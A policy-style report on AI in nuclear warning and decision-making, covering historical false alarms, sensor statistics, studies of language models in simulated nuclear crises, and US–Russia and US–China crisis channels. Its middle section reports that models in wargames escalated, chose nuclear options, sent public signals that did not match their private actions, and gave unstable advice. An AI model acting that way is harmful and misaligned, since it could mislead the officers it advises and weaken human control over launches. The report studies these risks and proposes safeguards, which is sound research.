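AI would save little time in a missile attack, because better software can't make radar detect a missile any earlier in its half-hour flight. If AI cut the time needed to prepare a briefing from five minutes to two, the president would gain three minutes. That is worth having when the total is less than ten, provided the briefing is right. If officers had to check the AI's work, they would use up some of that time.

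The gain could be much larger in a crisis that lasts for days. Better analysis might have revealed the *Aleksandrovsk*'s cargo while American leaders were still deciding whether to attack Cuba. O'Brien also points out that warning systems serve equally to alert leaders to an attack and to reassure them that none is under way. AI that quickly explained a strange signal could help prevent a mistaken launch.

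But a government may use the time AI saves to act sooner. Cotton told senators that AI would "accelerate" decisions, and an "advantage" over an enemy normally means deciding first. The enemy then has less time and a reason to speed up its own decisions. This is most likely when a government uses AI to find and strike an enemy's weapons, because an enemy that expects to lose its missiles may want to use them quickly.

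Whether AI gives leaders more or less time to decide depends on its task. AI that helps a country understand its own warning data can give its leaders more time without threatening anyone, as long as they do not use the time to launch earlier. AI that tracks the other side's launchers or submarines makes that side's leaders feel they have less time, even if the AI never makes a mistake. A country could gain a few minutes from better warning software and lose more than that because its rival has become quicker to launch.

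## Whether the human in the chain really decides

Extra minutes help only if the people who get them can recognise and reject a false warning. In 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995, American, Soviet and Russian warning systems falsely reported missile attacks. People rejected the warning each time, so these cases are the best evidence that a human in the loop can stop a machine's mistake. They also show how much the officers relied on information that the fault had not affected.

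### Four false alarms

Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, described the American alarms to President Jimmy Carter in two classified memos. The first is in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House covering note, and the second is the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The evidence for the 1983 Soviet alarm comes mostly from later interviews with Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty.

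| Date | What the system showed | What contradicted it | Who judged it false | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack, including over 200 missiles from submarines | Satellites and radars were working but had detected nothing | Officers at several command centres, then an emergency conference | First doubts within a minute, a firm judgement in under six (Brown's account) |
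| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | No sensor had detected a launch, and the command centres' displays disagreed | Duty officers, then NORAD | Doubts almost at once, but 33 minutes until the last alert ended |
| 26 September 1983 | Five missiles from the United States | The number was too small for a first strike, and no radar confirmed it | Petrov | Probably under ten minutes |
| 25 January 1995 | One missile off Norway that resembled an American Trident | Its course led away from Russia | Officers in the warning system | Minutes |

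In 1979, a simulated Soviet attack entered the live warning system at NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command. Engineers had planned to test new software with a mock world war on an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force. NORAD's staff did not immediately realise the attack was false. The same attack appeared at four command centres (Wright 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*), so officers could not have detected the error by comparing screens. But the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, also received some data directly from the sensors, and those data did not match the displayed attack.

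The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, says that ten fighters and the president's flying command post took off, the latter without the president. Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown was writing within two weeks of the alarm, but he had reason to reassure the president. A later National Security Archive posting, which is harder to reconcile with his memo, reports that eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". If so, people at the centre of the warning system believed the warning for longer than Brown told Carter.

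After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that tests could not reproduce the failure exactly, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The June 1980 alarm had a simpler cause. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros in place of the missile counts, so they could check the line. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) blamed a faulty chip that randomly turned some of the zeros into 2s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles. At the other centres, the numbers changed without any logical pattern, and one display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

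Officers doubted this warning from the start but still acted on it. SAC's rules required the duty officer to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack, and in under two minutes he had ordered them to their aircraft to start the engines. The Pentagon's duty officer later called a "threat assessment conference", which brings in more senior people, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standard procedure, the conference triggered preparations to launch the Pacific Command's flying command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

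The fault returned three days later, while engineers were running the system in the same configuration to reproduce it. The software they had added to catch it did not work immediately, and SAC crews started their engines again. This time officers contained the incident before it reached a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

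In the most famous story about these alarms, told by Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, a 3 a.m. call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with news of 250 Soviet missiles. That call convinced Brzezinski that the United States had to hit back. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was a minute away from phoning the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection places this in November 1979, but Kimball places it on 3 June 1980, which seems to fit better because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

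### What Petrov did, and what Yeltsin may not have done

In 1983, the satellite system Oko reported one American missile to Petrov's command centre, then four more. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* reports that more than 30 checks confirmed the attack. According to Chatham House, a British think tank, readings from other satellites matched, and the system gave its report the highest reliability rating. That rating made Petrov suspicious, because the system should not have been able to give it in those conditions.

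Petrov reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles from one base. He had also spent weeks debugging the main computer and knew that the satellites had problems. Even so, he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reprints his remark, "I had a funny feeling in my gut." Physics Today notes that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. Later assessments blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting onto the satellite's infrared sensors.

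Popular accounts that Petrov prevented a nuclear war probably overstate his role. He reported to the warning system's headquarters, which reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. The satellite reports may even have gone to the General Staff automatically, bypassing Petrov, which *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), quoted by Chatham House, considers possible.

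The Soviet Union also does not seem to have planned to launch on a satellite warning alone. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, says the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the most likely result would have been a preliminary command that made the forces ready to receive a launch order. That would still have been dangerous at a time when Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. Russia Matters reports in a separate article that Petrov himself said foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism. Still, he gave the right advice when his computers supported the wrong conclusion.

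In 1995, Russian radar detected a real object, a scientific rocket built to study the northern lights. Its altitude and range resembled those of a Trident II, a US submarine-launched missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). Even a single missile could have worried the officers, because one nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere might have blinded their radars before a larger attack. Norway had told more than 30 countries about the launch, but the notice did not reach the radar crew.

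President Boris Yeltsin's account of the rocket alarm is poor evidence of how a president behaves under pressure. He said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his commanders, and some Western writers have called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear age. But Podvig thinks it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Russia was fighting a difficult war in Chechnya and had reason to remind the West of its nuclear weapons. There is stronger evidence that officers with a radar track settled the matter within minutes.

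### Why the officers got it right

Brown concluded from the 1979 alarm that the American system puts human judgement "in a position to override computer mistakes". Hart and Goldwater concluded much the same from the events of 1980. The record partly supports them, since the officers had authority to doubt the displays and other information to compare them with.

The officers also had plenty of practice in assessing warnings. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the American command centres held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the same period they held four threat assessment conferences, including one for an old rocket body falling out of orbit and another for a Soviet training launch. None of the four went on to the final stage, which would have brought in the president. An officer who had seen many warnings come to nothing had good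 reason to expect the next one to be false.

That experience can also mislead. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the command centres decided the June data were wrong. They wondered whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, saw a disturbing "complacency" about false alerts.

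Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, is even more critical. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that the American alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, and that officials avoided harder questions about the system by blaming a 46-cent chip or someone who loaded the wrong tape. His case is strong. These four alarms ended well, but they are too few and too different from one another to show how people would perform in a crisis.

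### How much one alarm proves

Attacks are so rare that almost all alarms from even a good sensor can be false. The numbers in the following example do not describe any real system.

Suppose that each time a sensor checks for an attack, there is a one-in-a-million chance that one is under way. The sensor detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one out of every 10,000 checks when there is no attack. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is real:

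(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%.

A billion checks would include 1,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 990 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms. The table adds a second sensor with the same error rates.

| Evidence | Real attacks reported | False alarms reported | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 100,000 | About 1% |
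| Two independent sensors agree | 980 | 10 | About 99% |
| Two sensors agree, but the second repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms | 980 | 10,000 | About 9% |

A small overlap in the sensors' mistakes removes most of the benefit of having two. In the third case, each sensor tested alone could still give a false alarm only once in 10,000 checks, so engineers would find the problem only by testing both together.

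The starting estimate matters just as much. If a crisis led officers to put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand, a single alarm from the same sensor would raise it to about 91%. The alarm would be far more persuasive even though the sensor was no more accurate. How likely each man thought an attack was beforehand may partly explain why Brzezinski was willing to believe a telephone report and Petrov was reluctant to believe a computer.

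AI models that share data are likely to resemble the third case more than the second. Two warning classifiers trained on the same simulations may have the same blind spots, and a fault in a merged sensor feed would affect both. If a language model writes its summary from a classifier's output, an officer who reads both has seen the same evidence twice.

### Language models in simulated crises

A language model that drafts assessments or ranks options could influence a decision even if every sensor worked. Researchers have begun to test how such models behave in simulated crises.

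In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states. Each pair met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose action had changed.

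All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Payne found no sign that the "nuclear taboo", the norm against using these weapons at all, restrained the models. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Under pressure, a model might reduce the level of violence, but none made a concession or withdrew.

Deadlines changed the results a great deal. Claude won all its games against the other two models without a time limit, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a limit and 75% of those with one. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise have lost at the deadline. This is worrying because a president deciding under attack also faces a deadline. But each model played only 12 games against its rivals, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

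Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected far more data from a simpler test. They started with 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations and made 9,514 prompts by varying the decision-maker's country and adding sentences about the stakes. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios on escalation, a model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

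The share of responses that chose either nuclear option, threat or use, ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its responses, but also had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9%. A model's average can therefore hide the rare extreme answers that matter most.

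The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that lets answers vary, so some disagreement was to be expected. Still, a commander who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. For three of the models, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear choices.

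Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. They may have learned the same associations from similar text, or their answers may reflect a real difference in North Korea's position. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, models from different companies and countries can favor the same options, so a government that consulted several might mistake a shared tendency for independent confirmation.

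These results continue a pattern from two 2024 studies. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented countries, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and that the models' responses shifted with the scenario. The newer work adds more recent models, longer games and real countries.

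An important limit of all these studies is that they simulate a leader rather than a command system. The models had no sensor data to check and no advisers to argue with, and their recommendations could not launch anything. Every one of Payne's games produced a winner, which may have encouraged the models to keep fighting. Jensen and colleagues limited the models to a few fixed options and had no correct answers to grade them against. The studies give reasons to test an AI adviser thoroughly before relying on it, but they do not estimate the chance of nuclear war.

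### Whether an officer would overrule the model

Neither of the 2026 studies includes the human decision-maker whom states promise to keep in control. Payne's models played the leaders, and nobody had to decide whether to follow the recommendations that Jensen and colleagues collected. Automation bias could lead an officer to accept a bad recommendation, or an experienced officer might dismiss it. Researchers could test this directly by giving trained officers a mix of right and wrong recommendations under a realistic time limit and counting how many of the wrong ones they accept.

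The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that whether officers caught an AI system's error would depend on how the wrong output looked. In June 1980 the displays were absurd and inconsistent with one another. A language model's mistake would probably be harder to spot in a fluent summary that reached every command centre in the same form. The 1979 alarm is the closer comparison, since the false attack was consistent and looked real. Officers caught it because they also had data that had not gone through the faulty system.

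Training and job rules also affect whether the human really decides. Bruce Blair, the nuclear command expert, said that Petrov had not been "trained and conditioned to respond to warnings by checking boxes". Petrov was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill, and Chatham House suggests that another officer might have examined the data less critically. SAC's duty officer in 1980 could doubt the display, but his instructions required him to alert the crews anyway. Although he was in the loop, he lacked the authority that meaningful human control requires.

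### Making the human role more than nominal

The most useful remedy is a second source of information that the AI system does not process. After the June alarms, American commanders changed SAC's instructions. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a military talking paper (Budura, 1980), SAC would no longer raise its readiness until NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or direct sensor data supported it. A similar rule for AI could forbid any alert based on a model's assessment alone. The rule would delay the alert if commanders had to wait for ground radar, and it would not help if an attacker had corrupted both sources.

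The 1980 reforms suggest two further rules. NORAD could not see what its computers were sending to the other command centres, so engineers added a display that showed it. Similarly, the analysts who supply an AI system with data should see the summary that reaches the leader. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to separate the job of judging whether an attack was under way from the job of responding to it. An AI system that drafted the assessment and then ranked the response options would combine the two jobs, so one mistake could affect both.

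GAO, the congressional auditor, judged that the changes should prevent errors like those of 1979 and 1980. But Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

Showing uncertainty on the display would help only if the figures were reliable. In 1983 the Soviet warning system gave its highest confidence rating to a false alarm caused by reflected sunlight. A 90% confidence rating is reliable if about nine in ten of the warnings that receive it turn out to be real, but no country has a record of real nuclear attacks to check this against. The display would be more informative if it showed which sensors have reported a launch, which are working but have detected nothing, and what the software has filtered out. If the system uses a language model, it could run the same question several times and show the leader any disagreement between the answers. Agreement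 would be weaker evidence, because the model could make the same mistake every time.

Officers could also practise rejecting the machine's output by training with planted errors. Petrov had learned how his system failed by debugging it. The errors would have to be plausible, because officers don't need practice at rejecting obvious ones. They would also have to be fairly rare, or officers might learn to dismiss every warning, as Brown feared. Trainers must also keep the exercise data away from the live system. After the 1979 alarm, the United States built a separate test facility for NORAD's software.

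Even good information is of little use without time to examine it. On 3 June 1980, the alerts ended half an hour after the first false display, although officers had doubts from the beginning. In a real attack, the missiles could have landed by then. One way to gain time is to take land-based missiles off high alert, so that nobody can launch them within minutes. Supporters argue that a false warning is most dangerous when missiles are ready to launch. The main objection is that an enemy might destroy missiles that could not launch in time. A government might also rush to put them back on alert in a crisis, which the other side could mistake for preparation to attack.

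A smaller step would be to let an unconfirmed warning trigger only reversible actions. In 1980, SAC's bomber crews started their engines and then switched them off, and Hart and Goldwater defended the order as a sensible precaution. But the other side may see such precautions and react to them. When journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one in a "chain reaction", a US defence official would not rule it out, and said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

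Governments could also set a limit on the yearly risk of an accidental launch and reject any AI system that would push the risk above it. But this risk is hard to measure. The United States evaluated 147 possible threats in 18 months without a mistaken launch. If each had carried the same independent chance of a mistaken launch, that record would be statistically compatible with a chance as high as 2% each time. Most of those cases were surely much safer than that, but this cannot be proved from the record alone. Engineers could instead estimate the chance that each safeguard fails and multiply the results, but this would underestimate the risk if the safeguards tend to fail together.

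A relative limit would be easier to apply. Before installing a new system, officials would have to show that it did not make a mistaken launch more likely than the system it replaced. They could test whether it sent more false warnings up the chain of command, and whether officers who used it caught fewer planted errors.

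## How existing crisis lines work and when they fail

A government that cannot tell from its sensors what a warning means can ask the other side over a crisis line. Nuclear-armed states have set up such lines since 1963. Some have carried urgent messages at dangerous moments. Others have failed because nobody answered or because the government with something to explain did not call.

### A message from Washington to Moscow

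During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had no direct link. Their letters went through embassies and coding rooms, and Washington took about 12 hours to receive and decode one of the longest. In June 1963, American and Soviet negotiators in Geneva signed a memorandum setting up a direct line. In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

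Each government promised to keep its end of the line working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. According to a statement reproduced by FAS, the United States wanted to reserve the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

The Washington-Moscow hotline connected teletype machines, which type out text sent over a wire. It was never a red telephone. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013) describes a 10,000-mile cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier served as a backup.

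The president and his advisers first agreed on the English text of a message from Washington. An operator at the Pentagon typed it, and a machine encrypted it with a one-time tape, a strip of random characters that the staff never reused. The sending government made these tapes and delivered a copy to the other capital through its embassy, so neither side had to reveal its secret codes. In Moscow, a machine decrypted and printed the English text, Soviet staff translated it, and officials took it to the leader. Replies came in Russian, so each side translated what it received and could check the original if a phrase looked odd.

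Military translators and communications staff work at the American end day and night. The two sides have tested the line every hour, with the Americans sending on even hours and the Soviets, later the Russians, on odd hours. Operators often sent passages from literature or encyclopaedias, which carry no political message and give the translators practice.

The equipment of the Washington-Moscow hotline has changed several times. In 1971 the U.S. and Soviet governments agreed to add satellite circuits. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added facsimile machines, so that leaders could also send maps, charts and drawings. Since 2008 the hotline has been a secure computer link that carries e-mail. According to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*, it can now carry speech too.

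### The line in the 1967 war

Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin used the line on the morning of 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. He and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages over the next six days.

On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, apparently by mistake. An American carrier sent aircraft towards the ship, which Soviet commanders could have taken for the start of an American intervention. Johnson told Kosygin that the aircraft were only going to investigate and asked him to inform the others concerned. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. The line was useful because the Soviet side could not have known what the aircraft were for just by seeing them.

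Two days later, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military" unless Israel stopped its advance. Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who was in Washington at the time, checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop, but he also moved the American fleet closer to Syria. The fighting ended that day. Johnson had learned exactly what Moscow was threatening from the line, though it did not settle the dispute between the two governments, which backed opposite sides.

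Thompson's check shows one reason the designers preferred text to voice. On a telephone, an interpreter has to choose words at once, and the listener may react to a slip or to the speaker's tone. A written message gives the recipient time to consult advisers and leaves both sides with the same record. However, text is slower. The time needed to draft, translate and deliver a message was tolerable in a six-day war, but it would take up much of the half hour a missile needs to fly from one country to the other.

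### The duty to report accidents

The 1963 memorandum gave the leaders a direct line but did not oblige them to use it. The two governments accepted that obligation on 30 September 1971, when they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, often called the Accidents Agreement. The agreement has no end date.

Each side must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. It must also do so if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, but only when such an event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". The governments are to send urgent messages mainly over the direct line between their leaders.

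The duty to report interference is unusual because it requires a government to admit that something may be wrong with its defences. The government also decides for itself whether the risk is serious enough to report, and it has a reason to stay silent, since an enemy could exploit the weakness.

It is also unclear whether the duty covers accidental faults, such as the American false alarm of November 1979. The simulated missiles were hardly "unidentified objects", and a mistake by the system's own engineers may not count as "interference". But American fighters took off in response, which the Soviet Union might have noticed, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later complained privately to Jimmy Carter about the danger. A failure inside a warning system can worry the other side as much as an attack on it, but the agreement is clear only about attacks.

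### The risk reduction centres

A line reserved for leaders in emergencies is poorly suited to sending thousands of routine notices. In 1983, a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed separate centres to watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident, handle nuclear terrorism and provide a place to discuss nuclear doctrine.

The 1987 agreement created risk reduction centres with a narrower role, as *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes. Each is a permanently staffed government office that exchanges agreed notifications with its counterpart abroad. The American centre is in the State Department and its counterpart is in the defence ministry in Moscow. Some American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had cut the plan down to limit Congress's influence. But according to CIA reports from the talks,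 the American negotiators proposed several roles for the centres, and the Soviet side insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

The two governments negotiate the format of each type of notice in advance. When one side plans a missile test, for example, an officer fills in the agreed details and sends them. An officer at the other centre translates the notice and forwards it to the agencies that need it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe such notices as "in essence preauthorized", because senior officials do not have to approve each one. The centres can also send free-form messages, though they rarely do.

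The U.S. Nuclear Risk Reduction Center employs diplomats, civil servants and technical staff (U.S. State Department, *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*, 2012). Its officers work in six languages (U.S. State Department, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*). They use translation software and follow written manuals that support staff keep up to date (U.S. State Department, *NRRC Watch Center*).

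The U.S. arms control centre in daily contact with Russia has only a handful of officers on duty at a time, in a windowless room on the fifth floor of the State Department (Hammer, 2023, *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*). It has two back-up sites and connects to Moscow through both satellites and undersea cables. The two sides test the line every two hours, and a person takes part each time.

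The centre sent its best-known message on 11 September 2001. The United States had raised the readiness of its forces after the terrorist attacks, and officials worried that Russia might misread the move. The usual military link was out of action because a hijacked plane had hit the Pentagon, so Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the centre to tell Moscow that the higher alert was "not directed at Russia". Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to call President George W. Bush that day and offered help, so Moscow was already inclined to believe the explanation. Still, the message could reach the Russian defence ministry at once because officers at both ends were already on duty and trusted the channel.

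Crisis communication can also fail without political hostility, as it did in the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. Neither government wanted to keep anything from the other, but Norway's advance notice went to the Russian foreign ministry and, for reasons still unknown, never reached the defence ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it to the Russian centre. That seems likely, since the centre belongs to the defence ministry, though an officer there would still have had to forward the notice to the crew.

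### Cyber incidents

The US–Russia cyber arrangements of June 2013 are the closest existing precedent for the US–China AI incident channel. Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced links at three levels. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical data about malicious activity. Either government could use the risk reduction centres to ask about a cyber incident that worried it. A telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

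The levels suit different problems. Technicians can compare an attacking program's code or the addresses it came from, but they cannot say whether their government ordered the attack. An official in the Security Council might know. A written query through the centres creates a record that a government asked.

American news outlets reported that on 31 October 2016, about a week before the presidential election, the Obama administration used the centres to warn Russia against interfering in the vote. The message reportedly said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied to actions in cyberspace. If the reports are right, Washington was warning Moscow about something it believed Moscow was doing on purpose, rather than asking about a possible accident. It is hard to judge whether the warning worked, because nobody outside the Russian government knows what Russia would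 have done without it.

The centre also shares information with members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes Russia, about who was behind cyberattacks. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that the United States first used this arrangement for the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders entered American government networks through tampered software.

Governments have rarely used these channels. From 2017 to 2022, the American centre exchanged only 26 cyber notifications under the Russian and OSCE arrangements combined, compared with almost 13,000 notifications under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The gap is partly because New START required a notice whenever an event defined in the treaty took place, such as the movement of a missile. By contrast, a government that suffers a cyberattack has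 to decide whether the attack is serious enough to raise, whether it knows who did it, and how much to reveal about how it found out.

### What still passes between Washington and Moscow

New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*), but most of the notices under it had stopped three years earlier. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States voluntarily kept sending notices until that June, hoping that Russia would return.

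The loss was large because New START still accounted for about two-fifths of the American centre's traffic in 2022, when the war in Ukraine was already under way. Most of the rest concerned conventional forces and chemical weapons, and much of it involved other countries. According to Hammer, by December 2023 Russia sent only occasional notices of missile launches about its nuclear forces. Officials expected the total number of Russian notices to fall below 10% of the 2019 figure.

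The launch notices have continued since the treaty ended. In August 2026, the Russian foreign ministry said it still sends them to the United States "on the basis of reciprocity", the Russian magazine Profil reported. The ministry was responding to a statement in which the United States and 40 other countries asked all states to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching long-range ballistic missiles or space rockets. Russia said the request was meant for states that have no such arrangements with Washington.

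The ministry did not say how it sends the notices, but they probably go through the risk reduction centres. A 1988 agreement, which does not depend on New START, requires at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches through the centres. In 2023, both governments promised to keep following it, and their officers were still exchanging test and maintenance messages. It is unclear whether the tests still take place every two hours, but there is no public sign that either side has closed its centre.

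The remaining notifications are enough to prevent one specific mistake, since a government that knows about a test launch is less likely to take it for an attack. The two sides no longer notify each other of the day-to-day movements of their missiles and bombers. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American negotiator and co-author of the 2023 history, told Hammer that the United States does not rely only on notifications to follow Russian forces, but had still "lost something".

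In March 2026, a Democrat and a Republican introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 8086* (2026), that would establish the American centre by law. According to a summary by congress.wiki, the bill would require Russian and Mandarin linguists at all hours. The Mandarin linguists would be useful mainly if China set up a counterpart centre.

### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Both differ from the US arrangements with Russia. The defence line carries scheduled calls, and one side usually has to request a call and wait for the other to accept. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room a couple of times.

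On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. American officials said that the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent about 12 hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials, who did not take his calls. They may have been punishing Washington, but they may also have been waiting for the leadership to decide what they could say, since officials without the authority to respond have good reason not to pick up the phone.

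A clearer case came in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The request reached the right office, but China refused it. Its defence ministry said that the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a call.

China had already cut back military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, says Beijing suspended the hotline, but in its own announcement China cancelled talks between regional commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore contacts, but use of the channel stayed limited.

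Some attempts have succeeded. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because US intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. Li took the call, and Milley later told senators that he had wanted to assure Li that the United States was not planning one. Unlike the balloon call, this call offered China reassurance and did not require Li to discuss an incident that had embarrassed his government.

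### The working group of November 2026

The US and Chinese armed forces also have a working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 to agree in advance on how to use crisis lines in an emergency. Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* and UA.News call this the group's first meeting, but Global Times (2026) counts it as the fourth. The Global Times count is more plausible, because Defense-Aerospace (2020) published a press release about a first meeting by video in October 2020, the same week as Milley's call. The confusion may have arisen because the November meeting was the first since the two presidents met in Washington in September.

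The Pentagon said the delegations discussed "additional channels" for managing crises and ways to communicate quickly, but gave no details. A Pentagon official responsible for China policy led the American side, and a senior colonel led the Chinese side. Officials at that level can work out procedures, but they cannot commit their leaders to answering a call.

A memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention matters more. China's foreign ministry announced on 26 September that China and the United States would speed up work on it, but American statements after the September summit did not mention it. The memorandum was still unfinished in early December, and disagreement among officials in the US administration had slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). At least some of the delay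 therefore came from Washington, although the usual American complaint is that China will not talk.

The United States and China have a longer record of regular talks about safety at sea and in the air. Their maritime consultation agreement dates from January 1998, and Taiwan's United Daily News describes it as the first confidence-building arrangement between the two armed forces. Under the agreement, officers review how well pilots and ship captains have followed agreed rules for close encounters. They met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai on 18–20 November, overlapping with the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen.

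These meetings might prevent another collision like the one in 2001, but they are not a crisis line. Both sides schedule them months ahead, and China cancelled them in 2022, when tension over Taiwan made them most relevant. However, Xi called for "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" at the three-way summit in Shenzhen, so Chinese officials can now cite their own leader in support of such mechanisms.

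### The line between the Indian and Pakistani armies

India and Pakistan have had a telephone line between their directors general of military operations, the generals who run day-to-day operations, since the early 1970s. Their staffs normally use it every week, mostly to discuss incidents along the disputed border in Kashmir. It is used more routinely than the line between the American and Chinese defence ministries, and generals on both sides can answer it.

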